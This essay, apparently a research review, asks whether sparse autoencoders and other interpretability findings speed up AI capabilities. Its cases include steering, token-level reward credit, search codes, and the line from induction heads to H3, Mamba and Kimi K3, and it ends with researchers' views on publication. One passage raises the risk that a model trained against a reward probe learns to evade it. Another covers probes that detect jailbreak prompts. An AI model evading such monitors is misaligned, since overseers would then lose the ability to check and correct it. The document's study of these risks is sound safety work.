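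SAEs trained on the same activations can also learn different latents. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that an average of 47 of the 50 latents with the largest effect on the loss had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random start. Many sets of latents can add up to the same dominant direction, and training finds a different set each time. When that direction was removed first, 73 to 99.5 percent of the top 50 had a match in the affected models. But only 44 to 68 percent of all latents did, so many of the directions a designer might study depend on the random start.

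### SAEs as parts of a model

Putting the 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4 would have required more arithmetic and made the model much worse, so such an SAE is no substitute for part of the model.

The latents could still serve as a compressed record of the activations. With a million latents, storing 100 active ones takes about 3,600 bits, at 20 bits for each position and 16 for each value. A 4,096-dimensional vector at 16 bits per value takes about 65,500 bits, or 18 times as many. The compression might help if storing or moving activations were the main bottleneck, but encoding each vector takes 8.2 billion FLOPs, and the decoded vector is inaccurate.

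A transcoder has better prospects because it can replace a feed-forward layer. McDougall and colleagues trained transcoders with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents for every layer of the Gemma 3 models. In a model with a 4,096-dimensional stream and 16,384 neurons per layer, a transcoder with 256,000 latents would take about eight times as much arithmetic as the layer it replaced. One with 16,000 latents would take about half as much as the layer, because it has about as many latents as the layer has neurons but can skip nearly all of the arithmetic for the second matrix.

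The team also fine-tuned some of their SAEs and transcoders to preserve the language model's predictions as well as its activations. This could make them more useful as replacements, since some reconstruction errors affect the predictions much more than others.

But a narrow transcoder is itself a feed-forward layer with few active neurons, trained to imitate another layer. Cetin's group trained such layers directly as part of a language model, with almost no change in accuracy. A developer can therefore get that saving with an ordinary sparsity penalty, without first training a dense model and approximating it.

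## Other ways sparse autoencoder features could improve models

A developer can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to improve a model without changing its architecture or running it on the SAE's reconstructions. Many such uses need only a few latents that track something useful, such as whether the model is checking its own answer, so an SAE can lose a lot of information and still help. The capability risk depends on whether latents work better for these purposes than the simpler tools developers already have.

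### Steering with a single latent

Steering means changing a model's activations as it writes in order to change what it writes. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) encode an activation vector x, record the SAE's error e = x − x̂, set one latent to a chosen value α, decode the result and add the error back. The other latents keep their values, so the new vector is

x + (α − zⱼ)dⱼ

where zⱼ is the latent's original value and dⱼ is its direction. Whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct is still in the vector. Steering also takes little arithmetic. If each latent has its own activation threshold, the program needs only one row of the encoder. In a 4,096-dimensional stream, that comes to about 8,000 multiplications per token, whereas running a wide encoder takes billions.

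*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering Gemma 2 models. Each method had to make the model include a given concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero, so a method could not score well by forcing in the concept and ruining the answer.

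| Method | How it works | Score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks for the concept in words | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Trains small matrices added to the weights | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | Adds the average difference between activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| SAE | Raises one latent | 0.165 |

The SAE did worse than a simple difference of averages and far worse than prompting. Wu and colleagues cautioned that the result depends on how well the latents are labeled.

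Jørgensen and Hansen replied that better labels make a large difference. They matched latents to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. In Gemma 2 9B, the latents for several forums scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting. The comparison with LoRA is not quite fair, because LoRA was scored on AxBench's original concepts. Prompting did better on the new, simpler labels than on the old ones, and LoRA might have too.

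Choosing the best matches also avoids concepts for which the SAE has no good latent. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features. Such an SAE could be good for steering toward some concepts but useless for most others.

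Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and expect it to be more useful in research than in products. Increasing the activation of a baseball latent also doesn't give a model a new ability, since the model could already write about baseball on request.

### Steering how a model reasons

Steering might help more where prompts work badly, such as in the middle of a long chain of reasoning. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make two 8-billion-parameter reasoning models switch between five strategies on demand, including backtracking and checking an answer by a second method.

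The researchers trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on the last layer of each model. They multiplied each latent's direction by the model's output matrix to see which words it made more likely. They then discarded the latents that did not strongly promote words typical of a strategy, which were more than 99 percent of the total. Finally, they tried each remaining latent on 50 sample responses and kept the one that most often produced the strategy.

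On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the chosen latents produced the intended strategy 76 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for steering vectors computed from contrasting examples and 43 percent for instructions inserted into the reasoning. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the figures were 87, 72 and 51 percent.

Fang's group then had the models retry problems they had got wrong, by inserting the word "wait" to keep them reasoning. SAE steering corrected 7 percentage points more of the wrong answers than "wait" alone, and 5 points more than ordinary steering vectors. The highest correction rate was 33 percent, on the MATH500 benchmark.

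These are percentages of the wrong answers only. A model that gets 80 percent of problems right would gain only 1.4 percentage points from correcting another 7 percent of its errors, and only if there were a way to identify which answers to reconsider. A separately trained router also chose a strategy for each problem, which may explain part of the advantage over "wait" alone. The comparison with ordinary steering vectors is a better measure of what the SAE added, but the 95 percent confidence intervals are clearly separated in only one of six cases.

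Steering could also reduce the computation needed for inference, if accuracy held up. In a preliminary experiment, subtracting a latent's direction made the strategy associated with it 30 percent less frequent and the reasoning 14 percent shorter.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, doubt that such latents represent reasoning. In 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they collected latents that were more active on reasoning text than on other text. Between 45 and 90 percent of these latents activated when a few words associated with them were inserted into unrelated text. They tested some of the latents further, and none reliably tracked reasoning. Steering with a few latents barely changed benchmark scores.

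Their explanation is that a sparsity penalty favors simple cues over complicated behavior. Suppose that reasoning text always contains a cue word, which adds a vector of length 1 along one direction. The reasoning itself adds a vector of about the same length, but spread over 100 directions in proportions that vary from text to text, so each component is typically about 0.1. If the penalty lowers every latent by 0.2, to a minimum of zero, the cue's latent is still 0.8, but only about 1 percent of the reasoning vector's squared length remains.

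A latent that detects reasoning poorly can still be useful for steering. Between 52 and 61 percent of the latents that Fang's group selected by the words they promote could control a strategy, compared with 27 to 33 percent of those selected by the words that activate them. Steering also worked much better than directly raising the probability of the same keywords, so the latents did more than insert typical words.

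### Giving credit to individual tokens

Reinforcement learning can turn information from latents into a lasting improvement, because it changes the model's weights and the finished model does not need the SAE. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question and a program checks them. Each answer then gets an "advantage":

A = (r − μ)/σ

where r is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that question. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training applies the same advantage to every token in an answer, so it discourages the good steps in a wrong answer along with the mistake.

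*SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses an SAE to score each token in an answer. It encodes the model's activations at each token and looks for tokens with similar latents in the other answers to the same question. A token gets a higher score if it resembles tokens in the correct answers more closely than tokens in the incorrect ones. The method then rescales these scores and adds them to the advantage. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics and two coding benchmarks.

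| Model | Math, GRPO | Math, with SAEPO | Code, GRPO | Code, with SAEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.6% | 38.7% | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.4% | 50.0% | 12.1% | 17.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 35.3% | 41.9% | 8.3% | 10.3% |

With GSPO, a related training method, the gains in mathematics were 1.4 to 2.9 points. SAEPO's average scores were also higher than those of three other methods for assigning credit to tokens.

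To test whether the SAE was necessary, Zhao and colleagues repeated the method on Qwen3-1.7B with the model's raw activations in place of latents. This raised the mathematics average from 35.6 to 36.5 percent, compared with 38.7 percent with the SAE. But nearly all of the SAE's advantage comes from the two smallest benchmarks, where it solved about eight more problems, judging by the percentages. On the four larger benchmarks, it did better on two and worse on two. The evidence is fairly good that this kind of token-level credit helps, but weak that latents are better for it than raw activations.

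SAEPO tends to reward words related to the subject, such as "volume" in a geometry problem, and to penalize punctuation and common function words. It also responds to correctness. Introducing a single error into a correct step lowered the score of the changed tokens by an average of 0.58 standard deviations, while correcting an error raised it by 0.16.

Comparing good and bad answers can still reveal an irrelevant difference. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on high-reward and low-reward reasoning. Its latents separated the two groups, but mostly by whether the solution was complete. An ordinary SAE, trained without the rewards, did not separate them.

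### Where simple probes do better

Developers can also get rewards from a model's activations without an SAE. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) used probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a concept in activations. The probes learned from claims and corrections that Gemini 2.5 Pro had checked, using web search to verify the claims. They then identified likely false claims by Gemma 3 12B and rewarded the model for retracting or correcting them.

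The full system reduced hallucinations by 58 percent. Only 10 points of that came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. The other 48 came from inserting corrections while the model was writing, with 13 from the corrections themselves and 35 from the rest of the answer becoming more accurate. Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, except for a 2-point fall on one. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini with web search.

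This use mainly serves safety, but its low cost could attract developers with other goals. One risk is that a model trained to satisfy a probe might learn to evade it. Prasad and colleagues reduced that risk by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. They saw no sign of evasion but acknowledged that it might appear with more training.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAEs with linear probes for detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. A linear probe on the model's activations was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single SAE latent could not fit the training examples. A detector with about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly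 worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. Steering keeps the part of the activation vector that the SAE misses, but a detector that uses only the latents cannot recover it, so a lossy SAE is good enough for detection only if it keeps the information the detector needs.

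Smith and colleagues decided to make SAE research a lower priority, citing this result and other groups' negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. One of these studies, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that adding SAEs to a set of simpler classifiers did not consistently improve performance. A blog post about the same study, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, says future SAEs may be more useful than current ones. Smith's group still kept SAEs as a tool for exploration. SAEs had helped them notice that their harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in brackets, which a probe could have used as a shortcut. But they thought they could plausibly have found this without SAEs, given more time.

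### Finding weak spots and choosing training data

Exploration can lead to a better model if it shows developers where the current one is weak. In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) looked for kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. For each word in a collection of about 80 million, they combined a 768-number embedding from a separate model with the probabilities that the two language models gave the word. They trained an SAE with 3,000 latents on the resulting vectors, giving the two probabilities extra weight so that they would influence the latents. They kept the latents on which the two models clearly differed and had another language model describe the words that activated each one most strongly.

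Llama 2 7B and OLMo 2 7B have nearly the same perplexity, 9.86 and 9.80 per word, but BehaviorBox found differences in how well they predict particular kinds of formatting and syntax. Larger models did better on archaic spelling and dialect. Chat versions did better on some kinds of dialogue, although their overall perplexity was much worse.

The SAE doesn't take the two models' activations as input, so the method works with any model that reports probabilities. Tjuatja and Neubig judged the results mainly by inspecting them. Earlier methods found weak spots by clustering embeddings, and it remains unclear how much an SAE improves on that. To improve a model, a developer would also have to find or write training text that addresses the weaknesses the method finds.

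Latents could help with that choice. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a method that selects examples that activate latents not yet covered by the examples already chosen. Suppose example A activates latents 1, 2 and 3, B activates 1, 2 and 4, and C activates 5 and 6. After choosing A, the method picks C because C adds two new latents and B adds only one. An older method uses tags that describe the intention behind each instruction, but it runs out of new tags before selecting 5,000 examples. A second SAE method, which compares examples by their latents, can select larger sets.

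*Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) applies a similar idea to images. It trains an SAE on image embeddings and uses the latents to tell common visual properties from rare ones, so the selected images can cover both. Developers could also look for latents that no training example activates and write new examples for them.

This only requires similar examples to activate similar latents, whether or not the latents match human concepts. Ordinary embeddings also place similar examples close together, so researchers would have to compare SAE-based selection with embedding-based selection at the same number of examples before crediting a gain to SAEs.

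### Sparse codes for search

SAEs have a clearer practical advantage in search engines and recommender systems. These systems represent each item as an embedding and often rank items by the dot product of that embedding with the query's. The Matryoshka method, a common way to shrink embeddings, trains a model so that the first few numbers of each embedding are useful on their own. According to *Beyond Matryoshka* (2025), the method requires training the full model, and accuracy often drops sharply at small sizes. The paper's alternative adds a single sparse layer to a frozen model and converts an embedding of, say, 2,048 numbers into about 32 active latents.

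With 8,192 latents and 16 bits per value, the sparse code uses about 35 times less memory than the original embedding, even counting the latents' positions. A dot product of two such codes needs at most 32 multiplications instead of 2,048.

*Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which SAEs outperformed Matryoshka embeddings in recommendation and image search. One of these studies included an online test in a commercial system with on the order of 100 million items.

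A lossy code can be enough for search because only the ranking of the results matters. Designers often adapt the SAE for this purpose. *The Future is Sparse* (2025) focuses on preserving each embedding's direction, while *PUMA* (2026) and *No More K-means* (2026) also train the codes to distinguish matching items from others. These changes improve search but do not necessarily make the latents easier to interpret.

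Sparse codes save memory and search time, and faster search could help a language model that looks up documents. But they compress the vectors that an embedding model produces without changing the computation inside the model. Search engineers were already using other kinds of sparse vectors before SAEs became popular in interpretability.

### Pruning and quantization

Features might also guide the compression of a model itself. Pruning removes weights, and quantization stores them with fewer bits. Many standard methods choose the compressed matrix Ŵ to keep a layer's output on sample text close to the original, by minimizing

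‖Wx − Ŵx‖²

This formula counts errors in every direction equally. With an SAE, a developer could give more weight to errors along the directions of important latents. However, the method would not protect features that the SAE had missed, so it would work less well with a lossy SAE.

Existing research focuses more on how compression affects features. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) warns that perplexity can miss damage to a quantized model's features. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) deals with keeping SAEs reliable on pruned models. This work mainly helps people who use SAEs to monitor models. A more sensitive measure of damage could also help engineers decide how far to compress a model, but they can already test the compressed model on the tasks they care about.

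### How much these uses add to capability risk

Token-level credit and data selection are the most likely to raise general capability, because both could help a model learn many subjects better. SAEPO has the stronger evidence. It also partly weakens the argument that SAEs are harmless because they come after training, since its SAE comes after the first stage of training but influences the next. The finished model needs no extra computation. A developer needs an SAE for only one layer and can sometimes download one.

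The gain is still modest. On Qwen3-1.7B, SAEPO scored 3.1 points higher in mathematics than ordinary GRPO, about a quarter of the 12.9 points gained by switching to the 4-billion-parameter model. The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters, and larger models that already reason well may gain less.

Steering a topic and compressing embeddings adapt a model to a particular job. Steering a reasoning strategy could help more broadly with hard problems, but so far it has corrected only a minority of errors in small models. Detecting harmful requests and reducing hallucinations mainly serve safety, and the strongest experiments on both used probes instead of SAEs. If probes or raw activations work about as well as SAEs for the other uses, publishing better SAEs would add little to what developers can already do.

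## Whether interpretability findings have led to better architectures before

Designers have had only a few years to try out superposition theory, but they almost immediately used a slightly earlier discovery by interpretability researchers at Anthropic: induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. Research on these heads helped shape two language-model designs, H3 and Hyena. This history is the best available evidence on how readily an interpretability finding leads to a capability gain.

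### Induction heads

If a text mentions "Harry Potter" and later reaches "Harry" again, an induction head makes "Potter" more likely as the next token. This takes two attention heads in different layers. The first adds information about the preceding token to each token's stream, so the stream at "Potter" records that "Harry" came before it. The second, the induction head itself, attends to a token whose predecessor matches the current token, in this case "Potter", and copies it. This works for any pair of tokens, even one that never occurred in the training data.

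Elhage, Nanda and their co-authors found induction heads in 2021 in two-layer transformers without feed-forward layers. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed that these heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They studied 34 transformers during training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and most in-context learning appeared in the same period. Changes to the architecture that shifted the formation of the heads also shifted the improvement in in-context learning. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was only correlational.

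### Recall tasks and the H3 layer

Attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so its arithmetic grows with the square of the text's length. A state space model (SSM) avoids this by keeping a summary of fixed size, the state, and updating it at each token:

xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ

yᵢ = Cxᵢ + Duᵢ

Here uᵢ is the input, xᵢ the state and yᵢ the output, and training sets the matrices A, B, C and D. SSMs did well on audio but worse than transformers on text.

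To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, tested models on two small tasks that Olsson's group had linked to in-context learning. In the induction-head task, a special token appears in the middle of a sequence and again at the end, and the model must output the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads a series of key-value pairs, then one of the keys again, and must output that key's value. For "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the answer is 2. The table shows the accuracy of two-layer models.

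| Layer type | Induction head | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Gated State Spaces (an SSM) | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| S4D (an SSM) | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that existing SSMs lacked two abilities: remembering the token that follows a particular event, and comparing tokens in different places. They designed H3 to supply both. Like attention, it computes a query Q, a key K and a value V for each token. In its simplest form, its output is

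Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The shift SSM stores the last few keys, so it can pair each value with the key just before it. If the text contains "a 3", the first multiplication lets the 3 through because "a" preceded it, and the diagonal SSM holds the 3 in memory. When "a" appears again, multiplying by Q releases the 3. The shift SSM thus does the job of the first head in an induction circuit.

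On ordinary web text, a 125-million-parameter H3 model reached a perplexity of 21.0, compared with 24.0 for Gated State Spaces and 20.6 for a transformer. A hybrid H3 model with two attention layers did better than the transformer, at 19.6. But a Gated State Spaces model with two attention layers reached 19.8, even though the Gated State Spaces layer had almost completely failed the induction-head task. The design drawn from interpretability therefore improved perplexity by 3.0 points without attention, but by only 0.2 when both models had two attention layers.

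### Hyena

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) extended H3 into a longer chain of multiplications and convolutions. A convolution adds up earlier tokens with weights that depend only on how far back they are. The team tested designs on recall and other tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", and made the tasks harder than those used for H3. On sequences of 131,000 tokens, Hyena recalled the right value 97.2 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for H3.

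At 355 million parameters, Hyena nearly matched a transformer's perplexity with about 20 percent less training computation. The saving came from removing the comparisons between tokens, so it grows with the length of the text. A Hyena layer was 100 times as fast as well-optimized attention at 64,000 tokens, but no faster at 2,000.

In the blog post *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), Hazy Research, one of the labs behind Hyena, says the work "would not have been possible" without several things, including research on the mechanisms of transformers, earlier long-sequence models, and new ways to define long convolutions. The Ermon Group, another of the labs, says the same in a matching post.

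### Where the recall test misled

Later in 2023, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained 17 language models for *Zoology* and found that H3, Hyena and similar designs still trailed attention. On average, 82 percent of the gap came from tokens that completed a pair of tokens seen earlier in the text, though these were only 6.4 percent of all tokens. On those tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41, better than the 3.43 of a Hyena model 20 times its size.

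Hyena had passed the recall test because the test was too easy. It required only one recall, always at the end, and usually had a small vocabulary. Real text requires many recalls at varying distances, which are hard for a convolution because its weights can't adapt to where the match is. Arora and colleagues modified fewer than 10 percent of the layers by adding steps that adapt to the input, and the resulting model outperformed the transformer.

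Interpretability research had found a real weakness, but a small test wrongly suggested that the new designs had fixed it. Proposals that rely on toy models of superposition could have the same problem.

### What became of the line

In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) made the SSM's updates depend on the current token, so that the model can keep relevant information and ignore the rest. They credit intuition from the induction-head and selective copying tasks. They based Mamba's layer partly on the one in H3, and Dao had worked on both H3 and Hyena. A Mamba model with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size.

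Mamba's successor, Mamba2, stores values in a matrix S and updates it as

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

where k is a key, v is its value and α, between 0 and 1, makes old memories fade. All of them fade at the same rate. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, added a way to overwrite one memory at a time:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

If β is 1 and k has length 1, the part in parentheses erases the value the matrix stored under k, and the last term writes the new one. This design, called Gated DeltaNet, found a pass-key hidden in 8,000 tokens of text 91.8 percent of the time, compared with 30.4 percent for Mamba2. The overwriting step, known as the delta rule, dates from 1960. Other researchers applied it to a relative of the transformer in 2021, before Olsson's group published.

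The Gated DeltaNet paper also describes an overfull memory as a "superposition" of several pieces of information. The toy model has this storage limit too, but the paper cites work from 1990 and 2021 for it, which predates the toy model.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Moonshot refined the design further in *Kimi Linear*. They introduced Kimi Delta Attention, which has finer control over what fades from memory. They compared a 48-billion-parameter model that mixed it with full attention to one that used full attention throughout. The hybrid did better on every task they evaluated, needed up to 75 percent less memory for stored keys and values, and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context.

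In July 2026 this layer appeared in Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that trailed only the strongest proprietary models (Kimi, 2026). Three of every four attention layers in K3 use Kimi Delta Attention, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Moonshot estimates that K3 turns training computation into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, but that figure combines the new attention with sparser experts, better data and other changes. The announcement doesn't mention interpretability. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists large hybrids from NVIDIA, Tencent and Alibaba's Qwen team that also use Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet layers.

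Hyena went in the same direction. Together AI's *StripedHyena 7B* describes a 7-billion-parameter model made by grafting parts of Hyena and the transformer together.

H3's shift SSM outlasted the architecture as a whole. Gu and Dao point out that it amounts to an ordinary short convolution. Mamba and Gated DeltaNet also have short convolutions, and Moonshot's diagram of K3's attention layer shows convolutions too. Lahoti and colleagues found that Mamba-3 can do without these convolutions, which designers had come to think essential. Its new update rule, which they derived from the mathematics of continuous systems, already mixes in the previous token.

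Researchers also still use the induction-head task as a test. *Geometric SSM* (2025) uses a harder version in which the model must recognize a sequence of several tokens before recalling what followed it.

### Chan's reply and Potts's examples

The blog post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presented H3 as the first real example of a harm that had been mostly theoretical. The post argued that H3 and Hyena were unlikely to speed up AI much, but treated them as evidence that understanding AI systems better also makes those systems more capable. One commenter judged interpretability research as a whole harmful on balance, partly because more papers use interpretability for capabilities than for alignment.

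Lawrence Chan replied that authors had credited interpretability with advances before, but that, as far as Chan knew, none of those advances had contributed to a state-of-the-art model or held up as models grew. Chan thought H3 should hardly change anyone's mind in either direction.

The reply still holds for the original H3 and Hyena. It is harder to defend for the whole line of architectures, because K3 uses a descendant of Mamba, and Mamba's designers did credit induction heads. The post's author also thought this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art, and hybrids have since come close. But the later steps relied on the delta rule and on gating, which recurrent networks had used for decades. No experiment shows how much of K3's efficiency comes from interpretability findings.

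Potts argues that the record is much better than skeptics think. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to show which parts of an image a network responds to, and used it to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. Potts also lists better ways of steering language models, H3 and the later model BASED, and register tokens, extra tokens that improved image transformers. Another example is the study of attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning.

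If Potts is right about Zeiler and Fergus, their classifier is a counterexample to Chan's claim about state-of-the-art models, though not clearly to the claim about lasting gains. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as interpretability. Potts includes any close analysis of how networks learn and behave, even informal experiments by engineers. By that definition, interpretability has certainly improved models, because engineers could hardly work without it. But the benefit of informal debugging is weak evidence about the risk of publishing research on superposition. Chan and Potts both mention better ways of encoding word positions as a lasting improvement, but only Potts credits interpretability for it.

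### Four tests of influence

A citation is weak evidence of influence, since authors also cite work to explain or promote a design they reached in another way. A finding has had real influence on capabilities if a design passes four tests:

1. The designers cite the finding as a reason for the design.
2. The design depends on it, so that they would have built something different without it.
3. Nobody would soon have found the same design anyway.
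4. The gain survives in much larger models.

H3 and Hyena clearly pass the first test. They partly pass the second, because the recall tasks shaped both layers, but H3's multiplications came from an earlier, more efficient form of attention. It is doubtful that they pass the third. Research on associative recall goes back to 1969, and researchers had used it to test neural networks by 2016. By 2021, others had identified poor recall as a weakness of efficient alternatives to attention. Olsson's group gave designers a stronger reason to care about recall, which may have saved some time, but probably not years.

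The table applies the same tests to later designs and to those connected with superposition.

| Design | Cites the finding | Depends on it | Unlikely to appear soon otherwise | Gain survives scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H3 and Hyena | Yes | Partly | Doubtful | Only in hybrids, at moderate size |
| Mamba | Yes | Partly | Doubtful | Yes, through its successors in hybrids |
| Kong's split neurons | Yes | Partly | Doubtful | Untested |
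| SoLU | Yes | Yes | Possibly | No clear gain to begin with |
| Fine-grained experts | No | No | No | Yes |

Mamba comes closest to passing all four tests. Among the designs connected with superposition, those that draw most on the theory have shown no gain at scale. Fine-grained experts have shown gains at scale, but the DeepSeekMoE and PEER papers cite no research on superposition. Liu's group used superposition to explain the success of nGPT, but explaining an existing design doesn't pass the second test.

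### What a thin record can show

Chan also cautioned against taking reassurance from past failures, because so few advances of any kind last that each failure is weak evidence, and a single success could have a very large effect. If one interpretability finding in 20 led to an architecture that halved the cost of training, there would be a 60 percent chance that ten findings produced no such architecture, so ten failures would be unsurprising. Over 30 findings, the chance of at least one success would be 79 percent.

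The record is also incomplete. Companies that keep their architectures secret may have used interpretability findings without saying so, and researchers seldom publish failed attempts. The true success rate could therefore be higher or lower than it looks.

Induction heads may also have been unusually easy to use. They gave designers a specific algorithm to reproduce and a test that a two-layer model could pass or fail. Superposition theory has not yet produced a comparable test, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from it about how to design models. A typical finding about superposition is therefore probably less useful to designers than induction heads were, but past cases don't rule out exceptions.

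## What researchers have said about risk and publication

Lawrence Chan later said that concern about H3 was one reason he and Marius Hobbhahn wrote their April 2023 post on whether to publish interpretability research. They found no general answer. They thought researchers should compare how much a piece of work would help safety with how much it could help capabilities, and choose its audience accordingly.

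### Differential publishing

Hobbhahn and Chan saw strong reasons to publish. Making AI systems safe probably takes many people working on different parts of the problem, and they can only build on work they can read. Publication also brings criticism, attracts newcomers and gives young organizations credibility. But most people in machine learning care more about better models than about safety, and nobody can take a finding back once it is online.

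They proposed differential publishing, which means showing high-risk work to a small trusted group first and publishing low-risk work widely. They listed forums where many readers care about safety, and then public preprints, as steps between a private draft and a major conference. These steps don't reliably limit who sees the work, because a forum post can reach a huge audience if it spreads on social media, as one by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda did.

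They considered it very low-risk to publish another example of a known kind of finding, such as one more circuit. They thought detection methods such as probes were less risky than foundational insights, which can lead to new architectures or training methods. By this standard, fitting a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to one more model carries little risk, but a general theory of superposition could carry a lot.

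Hobbhahn and Chan thought a breakthrough on superposition might make transformers both easier to understand and cheaper to run. This could be better than developers making progress through scale and trial and error. But they expected developers to quickly modify the new designs in ways that again made them harder to interpret.

### Nanda, Bushnaq and Soares

Hobbhahn and Chan also collected opinions from other researchers, including Nanda, who guessed that work on superposition was mostly harmless. Nanda called understanding superposition one of the biggest open problems in the field and "well worth the capabilities externalities", meaning the side effects on AI progress.

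Nanda wanted a large field with many academics, and considered "do no harm" too high a standard for a field like that. Nanda suggested that researchers ask whether a result would directly help someone build stronger models without adding to anyone's understanding. Predicting what others might eventually build on a fundamental insight was too hard, in Nanda's view, and trying to do so would paralyze people. Nanda also cared more about which projects researchers choose than about what they publish, because a result too harmful to publish was probably not worth producing. Stephen Casper, who stressed that interpretability often reduces performance, made a similar point.

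Lucius Bushnaq was more worried about what would happen if the research succeeded. Bushnaq thought that aligning a model and detecting deception would require enough understanding to write a language model by hand in C that performed about as well as GPT-2. That much insight could lead to massive capability gains, because engineers had found current architectures mostly by guesswork and there was little sign that these were close to the limit of what the hardware and data allowed. Bushnaq wanted researchers to set up vetting and confidentiality agreements early, even if they relied only on honor, to avoid losing time on this when the stakes were higher.

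Nate Soares would have preferred a large community whose members shared research freely with each other but not with the rest of the world. They would promise not to use the results to advance capabilities until humanity understood intelligence well enough to use them wisely.

In a separate post that month, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares was less strict about publishing current work. Soares guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and acknowledged that secrecy would hinder its growth. But Soares thought that if the field succeeded well enough to matter for safety, it would probably find serious capability improvements along the way, and would have to stop publishing openly before it got there. Soares also thought it much more important to stop open publication of direct capabilities research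 than of interpretability research.

One contributor, identified only as Richard, favored publishing almost all interpretability research and thought the field had much bigger things to worry about. Neither Bushnaq nor Soares described the interpretability research of 2023 as dangerous, so the contributors disagreed less about that work than about whether to prepare for secrecy later.

### Whether safety value and capability risk rise together

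These opinions share the premise that interpretability will become more useful for building stronger models as it becomes more useful for safety. Hobbhahn and Chan thought the two kinds of usefulness were probably proportional, and Nanda expected them to be fairly closely correlated. If they are right, interpretability may have done little harm so far only because it is still weak.

A commenter on their post compared neural network theory to quantum mechanics, which does not divide into one branch for reactors and another for bombs. The commenter doubted that anyone could tell in advance which insights would favor safety, and expected this to become clear only years after publication.

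SAEs are weak evidence for the premise. They have so far brought only modest gains in either safety or capabilities, which fits the premise but would also fit almost any other relationship between the two.

Some individual projects clearly depart from it. Weight-sparse transformers are easier to interpret but take far more compute to run, and the probes that Prasad's group trained reduced hallucinations without improving general ability. In both cases researchers could see from the results that the work helped safety more than general capability.

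The theory of superposition is harder to classify because, four years after the toy-model paper, researchers still disagree about whether designers should want more superposition or less. This disagreement supports the commenter's doubt. Differential publishing is therefore easiest to apply to trained SAEs, where it matters least, and hardest to apply to the theory.

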